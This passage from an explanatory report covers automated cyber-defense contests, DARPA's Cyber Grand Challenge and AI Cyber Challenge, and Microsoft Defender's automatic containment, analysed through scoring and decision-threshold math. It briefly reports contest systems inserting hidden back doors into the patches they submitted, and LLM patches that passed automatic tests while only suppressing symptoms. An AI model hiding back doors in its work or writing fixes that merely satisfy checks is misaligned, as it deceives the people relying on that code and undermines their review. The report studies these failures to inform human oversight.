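| Availability | 0 to 1 | The lower of two scores, one for passing functional tests and one for speed, memory use and file size |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no opponent broke into the service that round, 1 if any did |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 + n/6, where n is the number of opponents the system broke into through that service |

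A service could therefore earn at most 400 points in a round. Some of the confusion comes from the qualifying round, where the security factor could be zero. The organizers ran their own attacks in that round, and a system that left a program unpatched earned no points for it. In the final, only the competitors attacked, so an unpatched service earned 200 points a round until an opponent broke in, and 100 after that.

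A patch could increase processor time or memory use by up to 5% without losing points. DARPA kept the rest of the performance formula secret until the final so that teams couldn't game it, which meant the systems had to estimate how many points a slower patch would lose.

Replacing a program also took the service offline for one full round, so its availability was zero and that made the whole product zero. Opponents couldn't attack the service during this downtime, but they could download the patched program and study it. Changing a service's network filter, a rule that blocked suspicious traffic, brought the same penalty.

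### When a patch pays

Suppose a service has 20 rounds left and a patch would stop every attack but lower its availability score from 1 to 0.9. A program that ran 10% slower would not necessarily score 0.9, because the first 5% of slowdown carries no penalty and the scoring formula is secret. This example ignores any attacks the system itself makes, so its evaluation score is 1.

Without the patch or any break-ins, the service earns 20 × 200 = 4,000 points. With the patch, it earns nothing for one round and then 19 × 180 = 3,420 points, which is 580 fewer. The unpatched service loses 100 points in each round that an opponent breaks into it, so the patch improves the score only if opponents would otherwise succeed in at least six of the 20 rounds.

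With N rounds left, the patch loses 200N − 180(N − 1), or 20N + 180 points. Dividing this by 100 gives the number of attacked rounds at which the patch breaks even.

| Rounds left | Cost of the patch | Attacked rounds needed for it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280 points | 3 (60%) |
| 10 | 380 points | 4 (40%) |
| 20 | 580 points | 6 (30%) |
| 40 | 980 points | 10 (25%) |

The share stays above 20% however long the service runs, because the lost performance alone takes away 20 points a round. A system that is also breaking into its opponents through the same service can lose more, up to 400 points for the round of downtime.

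*The Only Winning Move* provides data from the final to compare with this threshold. At least one attack succeeded in 259 of the 1,422 service-rounds (one service for one round), or 18%. Giving all 82 services the example patch at the outset would therefore have scored about 17,000 points less than leaving them unpatched. If the patches had not reduced performance, the same strategy would have gained about 9,500 points. It breaks even when the patched services keep about 96.5% of their availability.

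A system could treat services differently, though. Opponents broke into only 20 of the 82, and an attack that had worked once would probably work again. A service under repeated attack earns 100 points a round, so with three rounds left the example patch yields 0 + 180 + 180 = 360 points, compared with 300 without it. Price and colleagues conclude that patching only in response to a successful attack would have scored higher. But successful attacks were hard to recognize, because the game gave each system reports of its programs' crashes, and a crash didn't necessarily mean that anybody had broken in.

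Waiting for the first break-in before patching is a good strategy only because the rules penalized break-ins so lightly. The JadePuffer agent, by contrast, needed only one intrusion to wipe entire databases. If a break-in took away 4,000 points, as much as 20 rounds of normal service, the 580-point patch would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeded 14.5%. A defender who waited for proof would already have lost those 4,000 points.

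### Scores and ranks

The table combines the final scores with the component ranks in University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The university helped to build Xandra.

| System | Team | Points | Defense | Offense | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
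| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

The winner ranked only sixth of seven in both defense and offense. The offense ranks match Team Shellphish's separate count of the flags each system captured, and the defense ranks match its count of the service-rounds in which each system lost a flag.

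The main explanation is that Mayhem malfunctioned. In the first 49 rounds, it broke into ten services, more than any other system, and captured 185 of its eventual 187 flags. It ranked fourth in defense at that point. Then it largely stopped acting because it was taking too long to receive data from the game. Team Shellphish says it was offline for most of the second half, while *The Only Winning Move* says it was idle for about the last 30 rounds. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* (2016) says it eventually recovered.

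The round-by-round scores show how few points Mayhem lost because of this. In the first 50 rounds, Mayhem built its entire advantage over an idle system, earning 145,014 points when doing nothing would have earned about 133,200. In the remaining 46 rounds, it earned 125,028 points, and doing nothing would have earned about 125,300.

It had also patched only ten services. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) breaks down the points each system's defenses gained and lost. Mayhem lost only 477 points on services that nobody broke into and gained 8,849 on the others. Xandra lost 13,441 and gained 15,071, for a small net gain. Defense was a net loss for the other five systems. Mechanical Phish gained 13,162 points on the services that opponents did break into, more than Mayhem, but lost 25,308 on the rest.

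The order of teams in the middle of the table is weaker evidence of their relative performance than it seems. In a service's first round, before anyone could have patched it, all teams ran identical programs and should have had identical availability. Their average availability in those rounds differed by up to 1.6 percentage points, and Mechanical Phish had the lowest. Mechanical Phish finished only 1.1% ahead of Rubeus.

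### Third place for doing nothing

According to *The Only Winning Move*, a system that never patched or attacked anything would have scored 258,500 points and come third, ahead of five of the seven real systems. Team Shellphish estimated that it would have scored 255,678 points, still enough for third place, under the harsher assumption that once an attack on a service had worked against anyone, the idle system would lose that service's security bonus in every later round.

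Both figures may be somewhat generous. If every opponent had already patched a flaw, an attack on it would have failed everywhere and left no success in the data, though it might have worked on the idle system. Team Shellphish doubts that this happened often, because Mayhem patched so little that it usually remained a target.

The same team also replayed the final with other strategies for Mechanical Phish. Without any patches, it would have come second with 267,065 points. It would have won with 271,506 if it had patched each service only after attacking it, when opponents might copy the attack. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, estimated the opponents' abilities from the first 15 rounds and used game theory to choose when to patch, which scored 268,543. All these replays assume that the other six systems would have behaved exactly as they did.

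Shellphish accepted the drawbacks of Mechanical Phish's strategy because it expected attackers to succeed against about 70% of the services, but they succeeded against only 24%. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also prepared for a much heavier attack than the one they faced.

*The Only Winning Move*, by the contest's organizers, defends its design and takes the idle system's score as a sign of how hard the problem was. Price and colleagues suggest that running the organizers' own attacks in the final, as in the qualifying round, might have given teams more reason to patch. All 82 services had a flaw, and on 62 of them no machine managed to exploit it. The idle system did well because its attackers were weak, and a skilled human attacker might have broken into many more of its services.

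### Mistakes without a supervisor

Shellphish had tested its patching methods on older programs and found that they broke or badly slowed fewer than 2%. It then dropped most of the testing from its system, Mechanical Phish. In the final, Mechanical Phish patched 78 services and had to withdraw the patch from 17 of them (22%), ten because the program no longer worked properly and seven because it ran too slowly.

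Mechanical Phish's worst moment came after it patched one service in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply, and it responded by withdrawing every patch, which caused a round of downtime for each. Over the next three rounds it earned 3,808 points, while an idle system would have earned 8,700. Team Shellphish calls the drop "cross-talk" in the scoring. Price and colleagues, without naming the team, describe a similar case as a real slowdown, where one service used so much processor time that healthy services on the same machine suffered. On either account, the system followed its rule correctly but removed patches that had nothing wrong with them.

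Another system had the opposite fault. It left broken patches in place even though the game reported zero availability, because its builders had, at the last minute, removed the code for handling such reports.

Some teams deliberately added more than fixes to their patches. Because opponents could download and reuse a patched program, Mechanical Phish put a back door in each of its own that, in practice, only it could open. Several other teams also added back doors, though nobody installed a rigged program. Mechanical Phish also added code to freeze the tools that opponents might use to study its patches, and this broke the live visualization for the audience. A company that accepted automatic patches from outside would need a way to check for such additions.

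### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against 14 human teams. It finished last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team in 14th place. The winner scored 113,555. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had said beforehand that any other finish would be shocking. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

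He also describes a line of code that the people on one team suspected was vulnerable but couldn't exploit. Mayhem produced an attack on it in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of a program state far too complicated for a person. He thinks people are better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack. Shellphish split the work along these lines, with its human members exploring the programs and Mechanical Phish helping to turn what they found into five attacks.

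According to Davidson, the machines took under five minutes to find and patch recreations of famous flaws, including the one that the Slammer worm had used, but they missed many others. A participant in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a discussion on the Dailydave mailing list, recalls a defending system that stopped an attack with a crude network filter in less time than even very good hackers would have needed to build the attack.

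### What the setting left out

The programs ran on DECREE, a miniature operating system that DARPA had created for the contest. It had no file storage and only seven system calls, the requests a program can make of its operating system, while Linux has more than 300. These limits made the programs far easier to analyze and left no customer records for an attacker to steal or destroy. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the final to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. They expect their own system to do badly on real software, just as those cars would have done badly in a city.

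The systems also got unusually good feedback. Each service's author had supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests of whether a patched program still gave the right answers, and the game reported the results. An ordinary company may learn that a patch has broken an obscure function only when a customer complains. The scoring formula also set a fixed penalty for a break-in, which was half the service's points for the round. On a real network, somebody has to decide how much downtime to accept to prevent an intrusion, and the answer will differ between a payroll system and a hospital's patient records.

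Attackers also had to follow rules, such as a ban on flooding a service with traffic. One team partly got around this ban by ending its attacks with an endless loop that tied up the victim's processor. Every target belonged to a team that had agreed to be attacked, and the air gap kept everything else out of reach. The contest therefore provides evidence about internal responses, such as replacing a program on one's own server, but almost none about automatic responses that reach a stranger's computer.

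The rules kept people out of the game, though its speed didn't require that. Nobody could have analyzed and rewritten 15 compiled programs in six minutes, but a person could have noticed in that time that a system had stopped responding and restarted it, or asked why it was withdrawing every patch at once. In the qualifying round, DARPA had let people monitor and restart their systems.

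## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2024–2025: machines that wrote patches for real software

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran on miniature programs that DARPA had written for it, so it did not show whether cyber reasoning systems could repair software that people use. DARPA tested this in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. By then, language models could read and write code. Forty-two teams entered, seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA announced the winner of the final in August 2025.

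Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the most detailed account of the contest, based on its database and the code of all seven finalists. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, and others at Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA run the contest, so they know it well but also have a stake in it.

### The contest

The final ran for about 143 hours. The systems received 53 tasks, 48 of which counted, drawn from open-source projects. These included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic and has 4.9 million lines of code. Experts had planted 63 flaws in this software, most of them modeled on old flaws but written afresh so that a language model could not recall the fix from its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not interact with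 their systems after deploying them, as *PatchIsland* (2026) describes.

Some tasks covered a whole project and lasted 12 hours, while others covered one proposed change to a project and lasted six. A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Most points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | An input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program |
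| Patch | 6 | A fix that stops every known triggering input and keeps the program working |
| Alert assessment | 1 | A correct verdict on whether another tool's warning is real |
| Bundle | 7 (or −7) | Correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw |

The value of the first three fell steadily to half by the deadline. A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour task was worth 6 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 5.25 points.

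The organizers then multiplied the score for each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. With 90% accuracy a system lost almost nothing, with 50% it lost about 6%, and with 40% it lost 13%. The formula was lenient because the organizers wanted teams to experiment. A programmer who found every second patch useless would probably mind more than 6%.

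### How Buttercup worked

Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, took second place with a system called Buttercup. To see how it worked, suppose a program for reading images trusts the size stated in the file. The program reserves memory for 100 pixels, but a malicious file makes it copy 200, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

Buttercup first compiles the program with sanitizers, checks that halt the program when it misuses memory. It then starts fuzzing. Random data would rarely look enough like an image to get past the first lines of code, so a language model reads the code and writes short scripts that generate plausible images. When the fuzzer stops reaching new parts of the program, the model writes inputs aimed at the part where fuzzing stalled.

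Eventually one of these files makes the program copy too much data, and the sanitizer halts it and reports the line of code. That file is the proof of vulnerability, because anyone who runs the program on it can see the crash. Buttercup collects up to 15 variants, because different crashes from the same flaw help locate the cause.

Four agents, each built on a language model, then work on the patch. The first looks for the root cause, which may be far from the crash. In the example, the program crashes where it copies the pixels, but the mistake is in the function that accepted the stated size. The second agent chooses a strategy, such as rejecting files whose size doesn't match their contents, and the third writes the new code. The fourth analyzes failed attempts and sends the others instructions on what to change.

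Next, Buttercup rebuilds the program with the patch, reruns the crashing files and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agents try again. Otherwise, Buttercup checks which known crashes the patch stops, so that it doesn't submit several patches for one flaw, and immediately submits the patch, linked to its proof.

Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19 of them, with patches ranging from one line to more than 300. The company chose mid-priced models on the theory that a well-defined subtask doesn't need an expensive one. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch.

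### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without language models, on the planted flaws for up to six hours per test program. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because Java programs tend to require more elaborate inputs.

The finalists found another 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed. The researchers credit this mostly to language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in any other way. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a proposed change, where a model could read the new code and work out directly which input would break it.

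In 2016, systems used symbolic execution to get past conditions that random inputs almost never meet. In 2025, only Team Atlanta still used a version of it, and language models did most of this work. Some flaws, for example, could be reached only through compressed data or text in a special encoding. A constraint solver has to treat decompression as a huge set of equations, while a model can recognize the format and write a script that compresses the malicious input. Long exact calculations were harder for the models. No system found either of two flaws in curl that required several cryptographic or bit-level steps in a row, because small errors accumulated.

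The division of labor was simpler for patching. The models wrote the patches, and conventional software compiled them, replayed the crashes and ran the tests.

### The final and the semifinal

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Andrew Carney, who ran the program for DARPA, presented these results on stage as 77% and 61%. The slides from his talk, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, count 70 planted flaws. The contest's administrator later concluded that there had been only 63, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%. That page mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

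| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the two rounds also differed in other ways. The semifinal ran the systems in a restrictive environment and gave credit for a patch only if the same system had also proved that the flaw existed. Each finalist then got $2 million and a year to improve its system.

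The totals also combine seven systems, whereas a company would normally run one. Team Atlanta got credit for 43 proofs and 31 patches. One other team got credit for 41 proofs, but no other team got credit for more than 20 patches.

The 18 real flaws, which nobody had planted, included six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The systems produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. Six flaws are too few to conclude much about C, especially since the systems patched many planted flaws in C. Three of the 11 patches came without an input that triggers the flaw. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Many of the Java flaws on their list let an input exhaust the program's memory, which can stop a service but doesn't give an intruder control of it.

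Carney put the average cost of a successful task, whether a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, at about $152. That average probably counts many duplicates as successes. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which implies about 2,360 successes, but the data in Zhang and colleagues show only about 430 submissions that counted as accurate. One system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 99 patches that counted as accurate gives about $3,600 per patch, which includes the cost of finding the flaws and of every failed attempt.

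### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reliability. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, and Theori's system. Both had been competitive until then and scored little afterward. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered, and another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. Even Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, did nothing useful on one Java project and reported no error.

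About half the planted flaws were easy enough to solve with a single standard technique. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied such techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Mayhem had won in 2016 despite a long stall, but in 2025 a stalled system earned nothing. As in 2016, a person glancing at the screen occasionally could have prevented some of the worst losses, for example by clearing a full disk.

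Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of accuracy penalties. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches counted as accurate, so it lost 16.3 points. Without any accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished ahead by about 227 points to 220.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

A patch passes the automatic checks if the program still compiles, the triggering input no longer crashes it, and the project's own tests succeed. A patch that passes can still be wrong. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with triggering inputs and crash reports. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Atlantis. Experts then read the patches that passed.

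Twenty of the 53 Claude Code fixes that passed every automatic check (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval fixes that passed (46%).

Many of the bad patches removed the symptom without fixing the cause. When a malicious file caused an infinite loop, the agents often capped the number of repetitions, which stops the hang but might also cut off a large legitimate file. Other patches closed one route to the flaw but left another open. A patch for PDFBox, a Java library that reads PDF files, tightened settings in the library's XML reader but missed a critical one.

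Some patches changed what the program did in ways that no test covered. One that was supposed to stop archives from unpacking files into forbidden folders rewrote the links in an archive, when it should only have checked where they pointed. Another gave images the wrong colors along their edges. A few patches created new bugs, such as a memory leak.

Patch accuracy varied widely among the finalists. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' counted as inaccurate. All 11 of Shellphish's were accurate, perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though 11 is a small sample. For the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, 77% were inaccurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Some of the patches counted as inaccurate may have worked, since the organizers also penalized redundant ones.

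Testing removes a lot of bad code. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) evaluated about 320 security patches written by language models and found only 24.8% fully correct. Just over half neither fixed the flaw nor kept the program working properly. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. A system that has an input that triggers the flaw will catch those, because the input still triggers it after the patch. A system that patches on suspicion alone, as three of the finalists sometimes did, can't run this check, and the project's ordinary tests won't catch these patches either.

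Even patches that pass testing are wrong too often to ignore. If each patch has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten patches are all right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A company that installed all ten without reviewing them would have about an 89% chance of installing at least one bad patch.

### The tools since 2025

The finalists released their systems as open source, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to help the teams fit them into real software. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Most depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer exists. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Buttercup is an exception, because Trail of Bits also released a version that runs on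 a laptop.

Chin and colleagues, most of whom are also at Georgia Tech, built a common framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, including three high-severity ones. The result is modest, but it is evidence that the techniques work outside the contest.

The language models in these systems have become outdated faster than their other components. The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models are much stronger at security work. Mythos and GPT-5.5, for example, completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They would probably find and fix more of the planted flaws, especially those that required long chains of reasoning.

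How many more flaws newer models can fix is hard to measure fairly, because the organizers are publishing the contest's challenges and the models may have seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024. Even with that model, Claude Code fixed 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval fixed 31 when given the inputs that triggered them. The elaborate patching agents of 2025 have therefore probably lost much of their advantage to general coding tools. The engineering around the model still matters, though, because a better model doesn't provide infrastructure such as a terabyte of disk space.

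### Writing a patch and installing it

These systems sent the organizers a list of lines to change, roughly as a programmer does when proposing a change to an open-source project. They did not install patches on running services. The systems of 2016 had replaced live programs, which caused downtime. The 2025 scoring had no factor for availability because there was no service to interrupt. A patch that failed the functional tests earned nothing but didn't count as inaccurate, because the organizers reasoned that a real project's automatic tests would catch it before it did any harm.

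The 45-minute average does not include the steps between proposing a patch and protecting a computer. One of the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, must read and accept the patch. The project then publishes a new version. Companies that use the code in their products must update those products, and whoever runs the affected computers must test and install the update.

Mistakes also do more harm as a patch moves from review to installation to mass distribution. A maintainer who rejects a bad patch loses some time, and users are unaffected. An operator who installs one may lose the service, and a vendor that sends one to millions of computers at once can cause more disruption than most attackers do. The contest therefore supports letting software write patches without supervision, but provides no evidence for letting it install them unsupervised.

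### Review as the bottleneck

When machines write patches this quickly, the slow part is deciding which ones to trust. Zhang and colleagues spent one person-week checking Claude Code's patches by hand. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 45 minutes for each of the 53 fixes, the same as the average time the finalists' systems took to produce a patch. The language model cost $119.53, or a little over two dollars per fix. The reviewers were security experts looking at flaws that the organizers had already documented, so a volunteer with an unfamiliar bug report might well need longer. Renting more computers can double a company's output of patches, but it doesn't give a project more maintainers to review them.

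Maintainers were already struggling with machine-written reports. According to Chin and colleagues, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, complained that Google sent them valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop". (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of security flaws.)

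A report in the contest's format would partly address both complaints, because the maintainer can confirm the bug by running one file and has a draft of the fix. Somebody still has to read that draft, and after a run of good patches a reviewer may start to approve them on trust. The same automation bias affects weapons crews, and it matters here because the reviewer is the main safeguard against errors that tests miss.

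*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in effect since September 8, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to "security- or safety-critical functionality". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and testing as code that people write, and developers remain accountable for all of it. The instruction does not apply to software from early research and prototyping until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A military unit that adopts the winning system from a research contest therefore needs a reviewer, even though the contest itself can still let machines patch freely.

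In weapons terminology, this puts a human in the loop for critical code. Unlike the point-defense exception, the instruction's AI rules make no allowance for urgent attacks, although the instruction allows exceptions to policy in general.

The review requirement is easy to defend for a single patch, because 45 minutes is short compared with the days an update often takes to reach every machine, and review can catch errors that passed every test. It is harder to defend when a system delivers forty patches at once. One reviewer would need 30 hours, or almost four working days, to get through them, and attackers often have a working exploit within a day of a flaw's discovery. The Department of War could hire more reviewers or have them start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use, but most open-source projects have little money to hire reviewers.

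Much also depends on which changes count as security-critical. Changes to code that checks passwords clearly do. Adding a size check to a program that reads images looks like routine maintenance, but without that check an attacker might use a malicious file to take over the whole computer. If officials read the phrase narrowly, many machine-written fixes for dangerous flaws will need only ordinary code review, but if they read it broadly, a person will have to approve nearly every patch a cyber reasoning system writes.

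## Automated intrusion response in company networks and simulations

A patch can often wait 45 minutes for a reviewer, but an intruder already inside a network may reach the database sooner than that, so many companies let software respond to intrusions without human approval. Most of this software follows rules written by people. Rice, Park and Kwasinski note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that companies already use scripts to isolate or reinstall a machine when a known attack pattern appears. They know of no company that relies on a defender trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points.

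### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that monitor a company's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains intruders without waiting for a person's approval. Microsoft says the feature has been stopping real attacks since 2022.

Defender first groups related events into one incident, using models that range from decision trees to small language models. An employee who runs an unusual Windows tool is probably harmless. But if the same employee has just opened a phishing email, logged in from an unfamiliar country and connected to a dozen file servers, an intruder is probably using the account. Defender then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Microsoft lists four main actions.

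| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Isolate device | Cuts a computer off from the network, except for the security services that analysts need to investigate it |
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory |
| Contain user | Leaves the account active, but protected devices restrict its logins, file access and connections |

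All four are internal responses. An analyst can reverse them by selecting the device or account in Defender's incident diagram and releasing it, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Isolation also ends automatically after a set time. In May 2026 it was still in preview and applied only to workstations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

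Administrators can limit automated responses in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how to exempt particular accounts, internet addresses or groups of devices. For each device group, administrators can choose full automation, approval for some or all remediation, or no automated response. This puts a human on the loop for some machines and in the loop for others, much as a switch does on Phalanx. Microsoft advises against exclusions, and customers must open a support case to turn the whole feature off.

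### The vendor's speed and precision figures

Microsoft gives a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors raised alarms at 09:23:20. After 102 seconds, Defender decided to isolate the computer, and the isolation was complete at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alarms. Most of that time went into combining the evidence.

At that speed, Defender would have beaten the intruder who began stealing data within four minutes, and the one who gained administrator rights in eight. It would have been far too slow for the 27-second intruder. The 128 seconds also start at the first alarm. The timeline says that the user opened the malicious file, and that the computer first contacted the attacker's server, sometime between 08:30 and 09:22. The attacker's code might therefore have been running for as long as 53 minutes. (A table in the same account puts its launch at about 09:23.)

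Microsoft says that Defender's containment decisions have a precision of at least 99%, meaning at least 99 of every 100 detections it acts on are real attacks. The company produced this figure from its own customers' data, and its experts help decide which cases count as real. Before releasing a new detector, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, recording what it finds without acting on it. It then releases the detector gradually, which matters because a faulty security update can disrupt many companies at once.

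### How many harmless devices get isolated

Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the software treats as attacks. The two can differ greatly when attacks are rare.

Suppose a company's software assesses 10,000 devices every hour, making 240,000 assessments a day. Intruders compromise one device a week, and the software catches 90% of these compromises. The number of harmless devices it isolates each day is 240,000 times the false-positive rate.

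| False-positive rate | Harmless devices isolated | Isolated devices that are really compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 240 a day | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24 a day | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | About one every four days | 35% |
| 1 in 185 million | About one every two years | 99% |

Software that judges 99.99% of harmless cases correctly would still isolate 24 harmless devices a day here. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

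Combining signals is the most promising way to get near the last row. Three signals that are each wrong once in 1,000 cases would all be wrong together only once in a billion if they were independent, but real signals rarely are. For example, a system administrator running a new maintenance script may log in at an odd hour, connect to many machines and use the same tools as intruders, which sets off all three signals.

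Precision also depends on how often attacks occur. If a second company used the software in the last row and had a tenth as many intrusions, precision would fall from 99% to about 91%, although the software would be no worse. An average across Microsoft's customers is therefore a poor guide to precision at a hospital with unusual equipment and few attacks.

### How sure the software should be

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of an intrusion at p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. If the software isolates the machine, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because isolation is a mistake only when there's no intrusion. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Isolation is better when

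p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

M should include only the damage that isolation would have prevented. If an intruder has already stolen the data, isolating the machine won't bring it back. Isolation also interrupts work when the intrusion is real, so the harm from that interruption should be subtracted from M.

The costs below are invented, but the differences between them are plausible.

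| System and response | False alarm | Miss | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop, isolate | $100 | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| Hospital records, isolate with paper backup ready | $200,000 | $2 million | 9% |
| Hospital records, isolate with no backup | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |
| Hospital records, block only suspicious connections | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |

The laptop's threshold is so low because interrupting a harmless laptop costs far less than an intrusion. At exactly 0.2%, the company would isolate about 500 harmless laptops for every compromised one, and those interruptions would cost $50,000 in total, the same as the one intrusion. The hospital's threshold depends heavily on whether the staff can work without the records for an hour. If they can't, a mistaken isolation may harm patients, and any dollar figure for that harm is debatable.

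The gentler response in the last row prevents only half as much damage, but it disrupts so little that the hospital can use it on weak evidence. Microsoft has moved in this direction. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on the company's blog, announced extended containment for critical assets. Microsoft says it uses special blocking methods for these assets to avoid lost productivity.

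By this rule, requiring 99% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm costs 99 times as much as a miss. No row in the table meets that condition, and the laptop is furthest from it. Microsoft probably set the bar high because it doesn't know each customer's costs, and because customers are likely to blame Microsoft for an outage that Defender causes but blame the attacker for an intrusion that Defender misses. A company that agreed with the laptop row could add its own stricter rules for laptops.

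### Waiting for more evidence

The rule compares responding now with never responding. In practice, the software can often wait 30 seconds and look again. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, treat this as an optimal-stopping problem, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to take an action that is hard to take back. (A standard example is deciding when to accept an offer for a house.)

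In their model, time passes in steps, and an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step. The defender can't observe the intrusion directly. It sees only the numbers of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and uses them to update p, the probability that an intrusion is under way. For example, suppose p is 10%, so the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 9. If the next alert count is five times as likely during an intrusion as in normal traffic, the odds rise to 5 to 9, and p rises to about 36%.

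Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategy is again to keep watching until p reaches a threshold and then respond. The chance to wait changes that threshold, as their scoring shows. In the version with a single response, which shuts down the service, the defender gains 1 point for each step of normal service, loses a net 9 points for each step under attack, and gains 12.5 points for stopping an intrusion.

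Suppose the defender is certain to learn one step later whether an intrusion is under way. Waiting during an intrusion loses 9 points. Responding by mistake loses 112.5, because it gives up about 100 steps of service and the 12.5 points for stopping the intrusion that would eventually have come. Treating these as the losses from a miss and a false alarm gives a threshold for responding of 112.5 / (112.5 + 9), or about 93%. Real evidence is noisier, which makes waiting less useful and lowers the threshold.

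The harm from a mistaken response also depends on whether the defender can undo it. A mistaken shutdown that lasted only 20 steps would lose the defender about 20 points, and the threshold would fall to 20 / (20 + 9), or 69%. A company that can quickly reconnect a device can therefore justify isolating it on weaker evidence.

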